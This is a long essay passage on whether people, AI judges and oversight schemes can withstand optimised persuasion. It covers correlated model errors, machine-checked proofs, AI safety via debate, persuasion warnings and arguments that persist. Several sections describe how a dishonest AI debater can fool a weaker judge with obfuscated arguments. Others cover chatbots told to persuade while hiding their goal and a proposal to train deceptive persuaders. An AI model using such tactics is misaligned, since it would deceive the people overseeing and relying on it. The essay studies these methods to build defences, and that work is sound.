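Millions of people now consult the same few AI models, which could make their errors more correlated. Suppose 100 people have unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and each averages their own view with the advice of one AI, whose error also has a variance of 1. Each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.5, so everyone is right to take the advice. But half of the remaining variance comes from the AI's error, which they all share. The variance of the group's average error therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.25, which makes the group much easier to fool even though each member has become a better judge.

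Consulting several AI models would help if their errors differed, but the evidence suggests they don't differ much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, models will become less independent as they become more accurate.

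Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives about 2.2 for these nine. The limit is 1/ρ, so no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.46.

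Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. The comparison probably favors people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human judges had said.

A measured correlation also depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other. Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by how much the human judges disagreed, and found that it explained only a minority of the panel's shortfall. But the questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so some of the correlation could still come from difficulty that this measure misses.

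Copies of one model may also respond to the same irrelevant details. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), four GPT-6 Sol agents each had to decide separately whether to take part, with a one-in-three chance of doing so. Reasoning brought the groups closer to the intended share, but it helped less when all four agents saw the same incidental subject line than when each saw a different one. Choosing at random is very different from judging an argument, so this is only a hint of what might happen when many people paste the same essay into the same assistant.

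It is less clear whether the models' errors spread to people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by three AI models with those on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. On 568 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation even among forecasters who reason separately.

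Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the general movement towards the truth explained the shift. This is weak evidence that people were not copying the models, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar moral argument may have more.

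People can use AI without giving up their independence if they form their own judgment first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined existing human and AI judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. In their method, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This was more accurate in all ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

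However, when the AI was wrong, the separate method did about 12 points worse than advice. People who had seen the AI's answer mostly kept their own answers, while the second judge, working alone, often made the AI's mistake. People and AI can therefore share errors even when they never talk to each other. An exploit that worked on both would do the most harm in those cases, because each would seem to confirm the other.

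None of these studies measured whether people who use the same assistant start making the same mistakes about arguments. Researchers could test this by giving some groups one shared assistant, other groups a different assistant for each member, and the rest no assistant. They could then compare which flawed arguments each group accepts.

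## Can scrutiny keep up with optimised arguments?

Adding judges to a panel doesn't help much if they all share the same weakness. A check that works completely differently from human judgment, like the one mathematics has, might help more.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however well written the proof is or however famous its author. The author has to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which leaves nothing to interpretation. Lean would reject the schoolroom proof that 2 = 1 at the step that divides by zero, because the author would have to prove that the divisor is not zero.

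Anyone who searches for arguments that Lean accepts should therefore end up with correct ones. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of 722 papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 open problems and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean version, according to the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the checker catches such errors, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, and three papers picked at random would all have lacked it one time in six.

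There can still be flaws in whatever the checker doesn't check. The largest gap is that the formal statement may not match the claim people care about. If somebody's formal definition of a prime number accidentally included 1, Lean would correctly verify theorems about the wrong numbers. Somebody has to compare the two statements, which is a much shorter job than checking a long proof, but as of mid-November nobody had done this systematically for the October results.

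Lean's guarantee covers only the statement it checks, as a December result shows. An AI model at OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must be the ordinary smooth sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

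The checker can also have weaknesses. Lean has had a bug that could let it accept a false proof, and a determined search might find such a bug before Lean's developers do. Still, a program has far fewer weak points than a reader, and its developers can fix each one for everyone at once.

The main limitation is that people must be able to state the question formally. Hardly anyone knows how to do that for questions about what is valuable, so a person has to judge at least some of the steps.

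### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for a person to judge arguments too long or difficult to check alone. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the person decides which system said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

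"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater raises only the point that most damages the other's case, so the judge never sees a full list of either place's merits. All the possible points and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are very good, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go who can only count the final score can learn about a position by watching two experts play on from it.

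Counting prime numbers shows why this can work for questions too large to check in full. Suppose Alice says there are 78,600 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them but can test a single number. Alice must say how many of her primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 78,600, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half the same way. After about 20 rounds, she is making a false claim about one number, and the judge tests it. For numbers up to 300 digits long, the debate would take about 1,000 rounds, while counting the primes one at a time would be infeasible.

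The general result uses *H*, a judge who can quickly give a yes-or-no verdict on a question q after reading a series of statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Alice wins a perfectly played debate if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Alice can say something such that, whatever Bob replies, she can say something else, and so on until the judge's verdict is yes. Longer debates let the same judge settle harder questions.

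| What the judge gets | Questions the judge can settle | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Those the judge can answer quickly | P |
| An answer with supporting evidence | Those whose answers the judge can check quickly | NP |
| A debate with many rounds | Those a computer could answer with modest memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

Debate would also weaken one of the cues that seem to help AI persuaders, the number of claims they make. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation gains little from the number if an opponent can pick the weakest claim and make the judge examine it.

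Irving and colleagues tested the idea on a very simple judge, a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence it reveals can't be faked.

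### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could say which half of Alice's count was wrong because he could count both halves himself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what can happen when Bob can't.

Researchers ran debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges, and found remedies for several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to use an ambiguous phrase and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment it made the statement, though only an AI debater could fully comply. The opponent could then question the copy, which wouldn't know which part of the argument was in dispute.

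They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. These are arguments in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the step where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

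1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false but can't say which without a way to find the factors. If the dishonest debater then splits one of the ranges in two, the honest one has the same problem. Nearly every small range contains no factor, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement.

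A judge could learn to distrust this trick, since finding a number's factors is well known to be much harder than testing whether it has any. Barnes and Christiano's arguments about physics were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, the debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for the sub-claim in the same way, and keeps going. The debater doesn't need to know whether each sub-claim is true. If it is, the debater is now defending something true, and if it isn't, the debater has gained another false premise to reason from.

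Checking a small random sample of an argument's steps works only if a wrong conclusion would require many bad steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single bad one invalidates it. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. But if a wrong conclusion required at least 200 bad steps, checking 20 steps at random would find a bad one about 99% of the time when the conclusion was wrong.

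Honest debaters often have to use fragile arguments too. An expert may know an answer from experience and concepts that took years to learn, but an argument a layperson can follow has to spell everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI can work something out briefly, the version a person could check may be too long for it to write down. In the physics debates, one honest argument had about 30 parts when it was less than half finished.

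The judge sees much the same debate whether a long argument is sound or flawed. One debater says the argument is almost certainly sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who accepts such arguments will accept false ones, and a judge who rejects them will miss many truths. When a chatbot corrected false beliefs about conspiracy theories, it could name each false claim, but here the critic has no specific mistake to name.

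### Putting a probability on each step

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the critic's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that claim, and a human judge settles the last small question. Alice gains if Bob's figure was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other direction, in proportion to the size of the error.

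Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing and Bob's doubts about her conclusion stand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always do about this well against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has, provided she breaks each claim into only a few parts.

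The same tactic would let a dishonest Bob reject a sound argument. If all ten claims are true and Alice's conclusion needs every one, he can still say that each has a 90% chance and that exactly one must be false. Alice can show that any one of his figures is too low, but only by a little. The protocol therefore guarantees a win to an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cast only small doubt on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if

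P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A lower ρ is better. For ten steps that all have to hold, ρ is 10, because ten separate one-in-ten doubts can add up to certain failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

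This method suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but it will lead people to reject some correct arguments that are long chains of reasoning. That seems acceptable when the steps are vague, as they usually are in ethics. People should probably be wary anyway of a conclusion that requires twelve debatable premises to all be exactly right.

The paper itself shows how hard flaws can be to find. The way the first version defined stability caused an error in the main theorem that went uncorrected for about a year. Three of the six authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

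Both kinds of debate rely on a person to judge the final small claims correctly. Both would therefore fail if an exploit made that person misjudge a single simple claim, such as that one kind of life is obviously better than another.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments with human judges give debate some support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people. Each question had one true and one false answer and concerned a scientific or technological development that few people know about, such as mirror life. About half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of people who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for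 a true or a false answer, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group improved, but its final score was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. It also started lower than the other group. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance with only 80 to 90 people in each group.

Pooling people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, helped more. The pooled verdicts were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Confidence was also a useful guide, since the most confident 28% of verdicts were right 75% of the time.

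AI judges gained less, with some improving and others getting worse. Panels made up of copies of one model tended to move away from the truth during discussion. With seven judges, those in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. Panels that mixed different models tended to move towards the truth, with figures of 11.1% and 27.8%.

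Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can outweigh substance even when both sides speak. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of them, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by adding logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length, or by relying on first impressions. 369 people each read one debate and chose the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The uncertainty range for this estimate is about 3 to 14 points, and the separate effect of each technique was too uncertain to establish.

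The result may overstate the danger because the other side's speeches stayed the same. A real opponent could have pointed out the fallacies, which is how debate should protect the judge. But the search was also very small. The researchers rewrote a debate only until at least one of six AI models shifted towards the rewritten side and none shifted away. Someone who optimised the speeches against human judges would probably do better.

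Debate's usefulness also depends on what it replaces. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a debate made people 6.9% more accurate about disputed claims on COVID-19, while a single adviser did not help. But the adviser in experiments like these argues for the wrong answer about half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people could ask a strong model what it thought, and no more elaborate kind of help did better overall. Debate seems most valuable when the adviser might be trying to mislead, since asking for its opinion is then no use.

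### Making exploits harder to find

No judge is likely to be free of weaknesses, so Christiano has suggested the more modest aim of making them harder to find. He measures a judge's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the judge behave badly. *Security amplification* is any process that makes such an input several times harder to find with each use.

Amplification protects a judge much better if each round makes exploits several times rarer than if it removes a fixed number of them. Suppose one argument in a million is an exploit for a particular judge. An attacker who can try a billion arguments should find about a thousand exploits. If each round makes exploits ten times rarer, six rounds leave one in a trillion, and the attacker has about a 0.1% chance of finding any. If each round only removed a hundred of the original thousand that somebody had already noticed, the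 attacker would still have about 400 after six rounds.

Christiano proposed breaking up the task so that nobody looks at the whole argument. One person might see only the question "Does x follow from a and b?", with each letter standing for a part of the argument that others have examined separately. A persuasive text would then lose much of its appeal, since nobody would experience its rhythm, confidence or satisfying conclusion. For claims that people can judge only by intuition, the process could check whether answers to many slightly different versions agree, and treat a powerful intuition as only one piece of evidence.

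Christiano counts somebody as wrongly persuaded if they would no longer endorse being persuaded once they fully understood how it had happened. But an argument might convince people and still look sound when they examined how it had convinced them, when they examined that examination, and so on without end. Adding more rounds of examination would not make such an argument harder to find. Christiano wasn't sure whether to call this a mistake, and found it hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong.

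The method also has more ordinary problems. Christiano later concluded that it can't work on its own. One sceptic compared it to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved people, which doesn't guarantee that the bureaucracy will behave well. It needs fairly reliable judges, because splitting the work won't help if ordinary arguments often fool the people who examine the parts.

### Is manipulation as easy to spot as to write?

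Christiano and Dai later returned to their disagreement about manipulation. Christiano expects that, in a world full of AI persuaders, automated systems will read most messages first and warn him about their likely effect. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and can predict which is most likely to change Christiano's mind for a bad reason, an equally capable defender should be able to predict that too.

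He admits that defenders must deal with every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But defenders can ignore messages from strangers, and can insist that anyone who wants their attention put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. The attacker would then be penalised even if defenders noticed attacks only afterwards, or only some of the time.

Dai considered a subtler attack, in which an AI might help somebody hold what looks like a normal conversation about ethics, perhaps over a long time, while choosing each remark to lead the listener toward a particular conclusion. The conclusion might be false without the listener or their AI being able to tell, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy.

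Dai also saw a danger in the obvious defence, a filter, which could learn what he would naturally say and flag anything else. If Dai then changed his mind for good reasons, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would increase the risk of being blocked. Moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think, and once people had stopped trusting one another's unexpected ideas, they would struggle to cooperate on improving the filters.

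Christiano replied that a defender should look at the effect of what people say rather than guess whether they are malicious. If a rational defender knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker chose to send this message, the attacker can't predict which way the defender's beliefs will move. The same principle limited the prosecutor in the court example. A defender would also eventually notice that a speaker's remarks always seem to push the same way.

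But this sign can be ambiguous. If a friend's honest remarks would support a moral theory half of the time, twenty supportive remarks in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million conversations, so they would be very suspicious. If the theory is true and well supported, though, nearly all of an honest friend's remarks would also favour it. Christiano concedes that a defender can tell which of two remarks is more favourable but may not be able to tell good evidence from careful selection, because only the attacker has seen the discarded remarks.

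The advantage therefore depends on the kind of manipulation as well as on skill. A capable defender can probably cope with false claims or threats, but the attacker still has the easier job when the dispute is about values, as Dai argued in 2018. Part of Christiano's answer was to postpone moral deliberation until the most dangerous period of AI development is over, as supporters of a long reflection also recommend. He worried that people would keep arguing online in the meantime and tell their AI systems not to interfere. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

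### Learning the tricks in advance

Christiano's argument requires the defender to be as skilled as the attacker, and Tom Davidson, another writer on AI risk, has suggested how to achieve this. Researchers would deliberately train an AI to persuade people of both true and false claims. A second AI would study the conversations and describe the techniques in terms people can understand, and a third would learn to spot them. The first AI would then look for new techniques the detector misses, and the cycle would repeat. Researchers would release only the detector, which should stay a few steps ahead of the AI systems people normally deal with.

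The detector could report how often a technique accompanies false conclusions. If an argument structure is three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones, a reader who was 50% confident in a claim should drop to 25% on learning that the argument for it has that structure. Persuaders would learn to avoid the structure, just as Nguyen expected distillers to switch to plain labels. Davidson sees this as an advantage, because persuaders would be left with less effective techniques. Honest persuaders would also have a reason to use methods that work only for true claims, since the detector would learn to recognise those too.

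In reply, one reader compared the project with research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If the project worked, it would produce a list of the most effective ways to deceive people, and the reader could hardly think of anyone they would trust with that list. Davidson himself thinks the worst manipulation may be too complicated, or too specific to its situation, for a list of techniques to capture.

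Somebody also has to know which of the persuader's claims are false, which is easy for trivia and possible for conspiracy theories. A detector trained on such questions might detect the same techniques in moral arguments, but nobody could check directly whether it was right about those arguments.

### Warning the reader

Ordinary readers don't yet have a detector like Davidson's, and good explanations easily mislead them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that people can trust wrong AI advice with a convincing explanation almost as much as they trust right advice. Warning people is a much simpler defence, and two recent experiments suggest that a good warning roughly halves an AI's persuasive effect.

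In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that goal. The researchers varied only what people saw on the screen.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
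| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI since 2 August 2026, a few days after the experiment ended. Learning the chatbot's aim did make a difference. People who saw it said they had argued back more in their minds, and rated the conversation as more manipulative. If Nguyen is right that people stop checking once an argument feels clear, the warning may have kept some of them checking for longer.

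The card quoted the chatbot's exact position, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The researchers chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade. They also note that the effect might wear off as people get used to such notices, and that a dishonest campaign could lie about its aims.

A warning can work without any information about a particular chatbot, so it doesn't depend on campaigns being honest about theirs. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short paragraph to read before a political conversation with a chatbot. It explained that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side.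 Across two experiments, warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. In the second experiment, also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

A listener who doesn't know how an AI selected its evidence may well be more accurate if they change their mind half as much. But these experiments used contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they can't show whether the warnings helped people tell good arguments from bad ones or just made them harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand want to know whether a warning would also weaken persuasion that does good. Building on the conspiracy-theory experiments, researchers could show the same warning before conversations in which the chatbot argues for the truth and others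 in which it argues for a falsehood. They could then see whether the warning reduces the effect of the false arguments more.

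## Which mistaken arguments could survive long scrutiny?

The warnings in those experiments only had to work for the length of a conversation. To mislead a long reflection, an argument would have to keep persuading people for generations, in summaries and translations and among audiences looking for its flaw, so most exploits would probably fail early.

### Surviving a retelling

People who find an argument convincing usually shorten it and adapt it to their listeners when they pass it on, so an exploit that depends on exact wording is unlikely to last. If each retelling has a 10% chance of spoiling whatever made the argument persuasive, only about 12% of the versions still work after 20 retellings.

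The result changes if some people who hear a spoiled version put it right when they pass it on. Let d be the chance that a retelling spoils a working version, and r the chance that it repairs a spoiled one. The share of working versions stops changing when repairs balance losses, which happens at

r / (r + d)

With d at 10% and r at 30%, three-quarters of the versions work, however many times people retell the argument.

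The readers in Claidière and colleagues' chains made repairs of this kind because they had understood the logic puzzle. Readers can't rebuild a mistaken argument from correct reasoning, so something else, such as a habit of thought that most of them share, would have to lead them back to the persuasive version.

Writers on AI safety reached a similar idea through a thought experiment. A researcher answers a hard question by handing parts of it to exact copies of himself, who hand smaller parts to further copies. Somewhere in this enormous tree, a copy might read a text that changes his goals and then send misleading answers back up. Such a text would resemble an adversarial example, but adversarial examples rarely turn up unless somebody searches for them, even though they are nearly impossible to eliminate. A likelier danger is an *attractor*, a pattern of thought that leads people who receive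 it to produce more of it, and that re-forms after small changes.

A pattern of flashing lights that made viewers pass it on would be a poor attractor, because a slightly wrong copy would probably do nothing. Better candidates look like ordinary human habits taken further. Each retelling might keep the same framing of the problem, or repeat an apparent solution that seemed too important to leave out. Nobody has to design an attractor, because retelling selects for it. Good arguments can be attractors too. A durable exploit would be an attractor that is far more persuasive than it deserves to be.

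The copies all have the same psychology, so a pattern that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest. A real population is more varied, so fewer patterns should be able to mislead everyone in it. But if many copies of a careful researcher would drift into a bad pattern over many lifetimes of work, a real research community might too, more slowly.

### Doctrines with an answer to every critic

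A doctrine that many clever people want to refute should face the hardest scrutiny, but some doctrines have built-in ways to withstand criticism. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) sorts these defenses into five types, using a classification Boudry developed with Johan Braeckman.

| How the doctrine avoids refutation | Example |
|---|---|
| Its claims are vague or change under pressure | When Christ did not visibly return in 1874, the movement that became Jehovah's Witnesses taught that he had returned invisibly |
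| Believers infer causes only from results | If a healing ritual fails, somebody must have performed it wrongly |
| It explains why critics attack it | Freud put opposition to psychoanalysis down to the critics' own repressed wishes |
| It changes the rules of debate | Some alternative therapists hold that every patient is unique, so no trial can compare patients |
| It has hidden escape clauses | Some parapsychologists suppose that sceptical observers suppress psychic powers |

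Boudry separates *immunising strategies*, which defenders add from outside when a doctrine gets into trouble, from *epistemic defence mechanisms*, which are part of the doctrine itself. He admits that the line is often blurred, but it matters for how long a doctrine can last. Freud's reply that his critics were showing resistance follows from his theory, because people who repress their wishes would resist being told about them. Anyone who learns the theory can therefore work out the reply without having heard it, so leaving it out of a retelling does little harm.

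Somebody can hold a doctrine that predicts its own critics without reasoning badly. Suppose Ben is 80% confident in a doctrine and hears experts attack it. If he thinks experts attack 30% of true doctrines and 90% of false ones, his confidence should fall to 57%. But suppose he accepts the doctrine's claim that, if it is true, experts are 95% likely to attack it because it threatens them. The attack should then raise his confidence slightly, to 81%. His arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the doctrine has changed only how likely he thinks an attack would be if it were true.

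This defence has a drawback that Ben can check without knowing anything about the subject. If an attack counts in the doctrine's favour, silence must count against it. On the same figures, his confidence should fall to 67% if the experts say nothing. Anyone who counts both criticism and silence as support has made a mistake.

Conspiracy theories have a similar weakness. According to *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020), believers can always rescue such a theory by adding conspirators or making the existing ones cleverer and more powerful. But each addition makes the theory less likely. If it requires ten separate groups to keep a secret, and each has a 90% chance of managing it, the chance that they all do is only about 35%. Believers who judge each rescue by itself and forget how many they have already accepted will not notice how unlikely the theory has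 become.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, treats dismissing whatever evidence critics offer as a central feature of conspiracy theories. Other philosophers reply that resisting contrary evidence is not a fault in itself. A detective who suspects a clever murderer should expect false clues. Scientists also protect theories they have reason to trust. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They looked where that planet should be and found Neptune. This defense of the theory was reasonable because it led to a new prediction that could have failed. A doctrine about what is valuable may make no such prediction.

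Boudry also describes a tactic that seems especially well suited to ethics. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it the *motte and bailey*, after a kind of castle in which people lived on open land, the bailey, and retreated to a tower on a mound, the motte, when attacked. The defender of a doctrine makes an exciting claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the exciting one. Suppose a moral theorist teaches that only pleasure matters but, when asked about justice or friendship, says merely that pleasure is good. Every critic who tests the modest claim finds that it holds up, so the exciting one seems to have survived many attempted refutations even though nobody tested it. Critics can stop this by first making her write down exactly what she is defending.

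A community can strengthen these defences. An *echo chamber* is a group whose members learn to distrust outsiders, so hearing more from outside doesn't help them. Nguyen says echo chambers exploit the ways limited reasoners have to think, and that it is too easy to call their members weak-minded. He also points out that such environments need no designer, just as a field of thorn bushes is hostile to walkers although nobody planted it. During a long reflection, a school of thought could come to regard its critics as confused simply because it trained most of the people who judged them.

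### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows a different way in which careful reasoners might go wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a fantastic reward delivered by magic. Pascal thinks this almost certainly a lie. But he also believes that he should take any gamble whose average payoff exceeds its cost:

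p × V > c

Suppose a mugger promises Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10¹⁵, the gamble is worth 1,000 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. If he had put the chance at one in 10²⁰, the mugger could have promised 10²⁴ days, and Pascal would still have handed it over.

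The promise alone would be a bribe, which the definition of an exploit excludes. The general argument that Pascal accepts matters because it would lead him to give almost anything to anybody who named a large enough number. His multiplication will be correct however often he checks it, so any flaw must lie in his rule for choosing or in how he assigns probabilities to extraordinary promises.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs, and each has a drawback. Pascal could ignore very small probabilities. But if a million people each ignore a separate one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. He could put an upper limit on how much any outcome is worth, but then he would care less and less about additional lives once enough were at stake. Or he could lower the probability as the promise grows, because hardly anybody can affect so many lives. This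 blocks the mugger's argument, but Pascal may then need an implausible amount of evidence before he believes that he really can.

Few people would hand over the wallet, so the dialogue is weak as an exploit. It has lasted as a puzzle, as the proof that 2 = 1 would have if nobody had found the division by zero. A more dangerous version would have a conclusion that people found noble, such as taking an irreversible step for a tiny chance of an astronomically good future. People who already cared about the distant future would have less reason to suspect the reasoning, and many arguments about large stakes are sound. For example, preparing for an asteroid impact is worth some money even though an impact in any given year is very unlikely.

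### Small steps

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known argument that can lead people by attractive steps to a conclusion most of them would have refused at the start. A simplified version begins by comparing ten billion people who all have excellent lives with twice as many people whose lives are nine-tenths as good. Many people would say the larger population is better, since each life is only slightly worse and there are far more good lives. They could then repeat the comparison, starting from the larger population.

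After 44 such steps, there are about 18 trillion times as many people, and their lives are about 1% as good as those at the start. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to a better outcome, then this vast number of people with lives barely worth living is better than the original population of ten billion. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion* and wanted to avoid it.

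A reader who is 98% sure of each of the 44 steps, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only 41% sure that all of them are right. This is a good reason to be wary of long arguments, but it applies poorly here because all 44 steps depend on the same principle. If the principle is right, every step holds, so the reader's confidence might barely fall as the steps add up. As with the obfuscated arguments in AI debates, critics can be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step is bad.

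Some philosophers now accept the conclusion and think people recoil from it because they can't picture such large numbers. Others reject a premise but disagree about which one. Experts have studied the argument for more than forty years without establishing whether it is a discovery or a durable exploit.

One protection is to write down at the start the conclusions one would refuse, then treat reaching any of them as a warning. This helps when persuasion is gradual, because people tend to forget how far they have moved. But many people in the eighteenth century would have listed votes for women, and a community that treated its list as final would keep its old errors. Reaching a listed conclusion is therefore only a reason to look again.

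### Can people be wrong about their own values?

A computer that labels a panda as a gibbon is wrong because the animal is a panda. Unless morality is objective, no similar fact can show that an argument has given someone the wrong values, which is why one participant in the 2018 exchange doubted that values could be mistaken.

Dai's answer is that values give more or less random results outside a limited range of situations. This covers only people whom an argument has pushed beyond that range. But Dai also thought that some people's values are very likely wrong, such as those of somebody who wants only to make the universe as complex as possible. Judging those values wrong requires a standard beyond what the person currently wants, and Dai did not say what that standard is.

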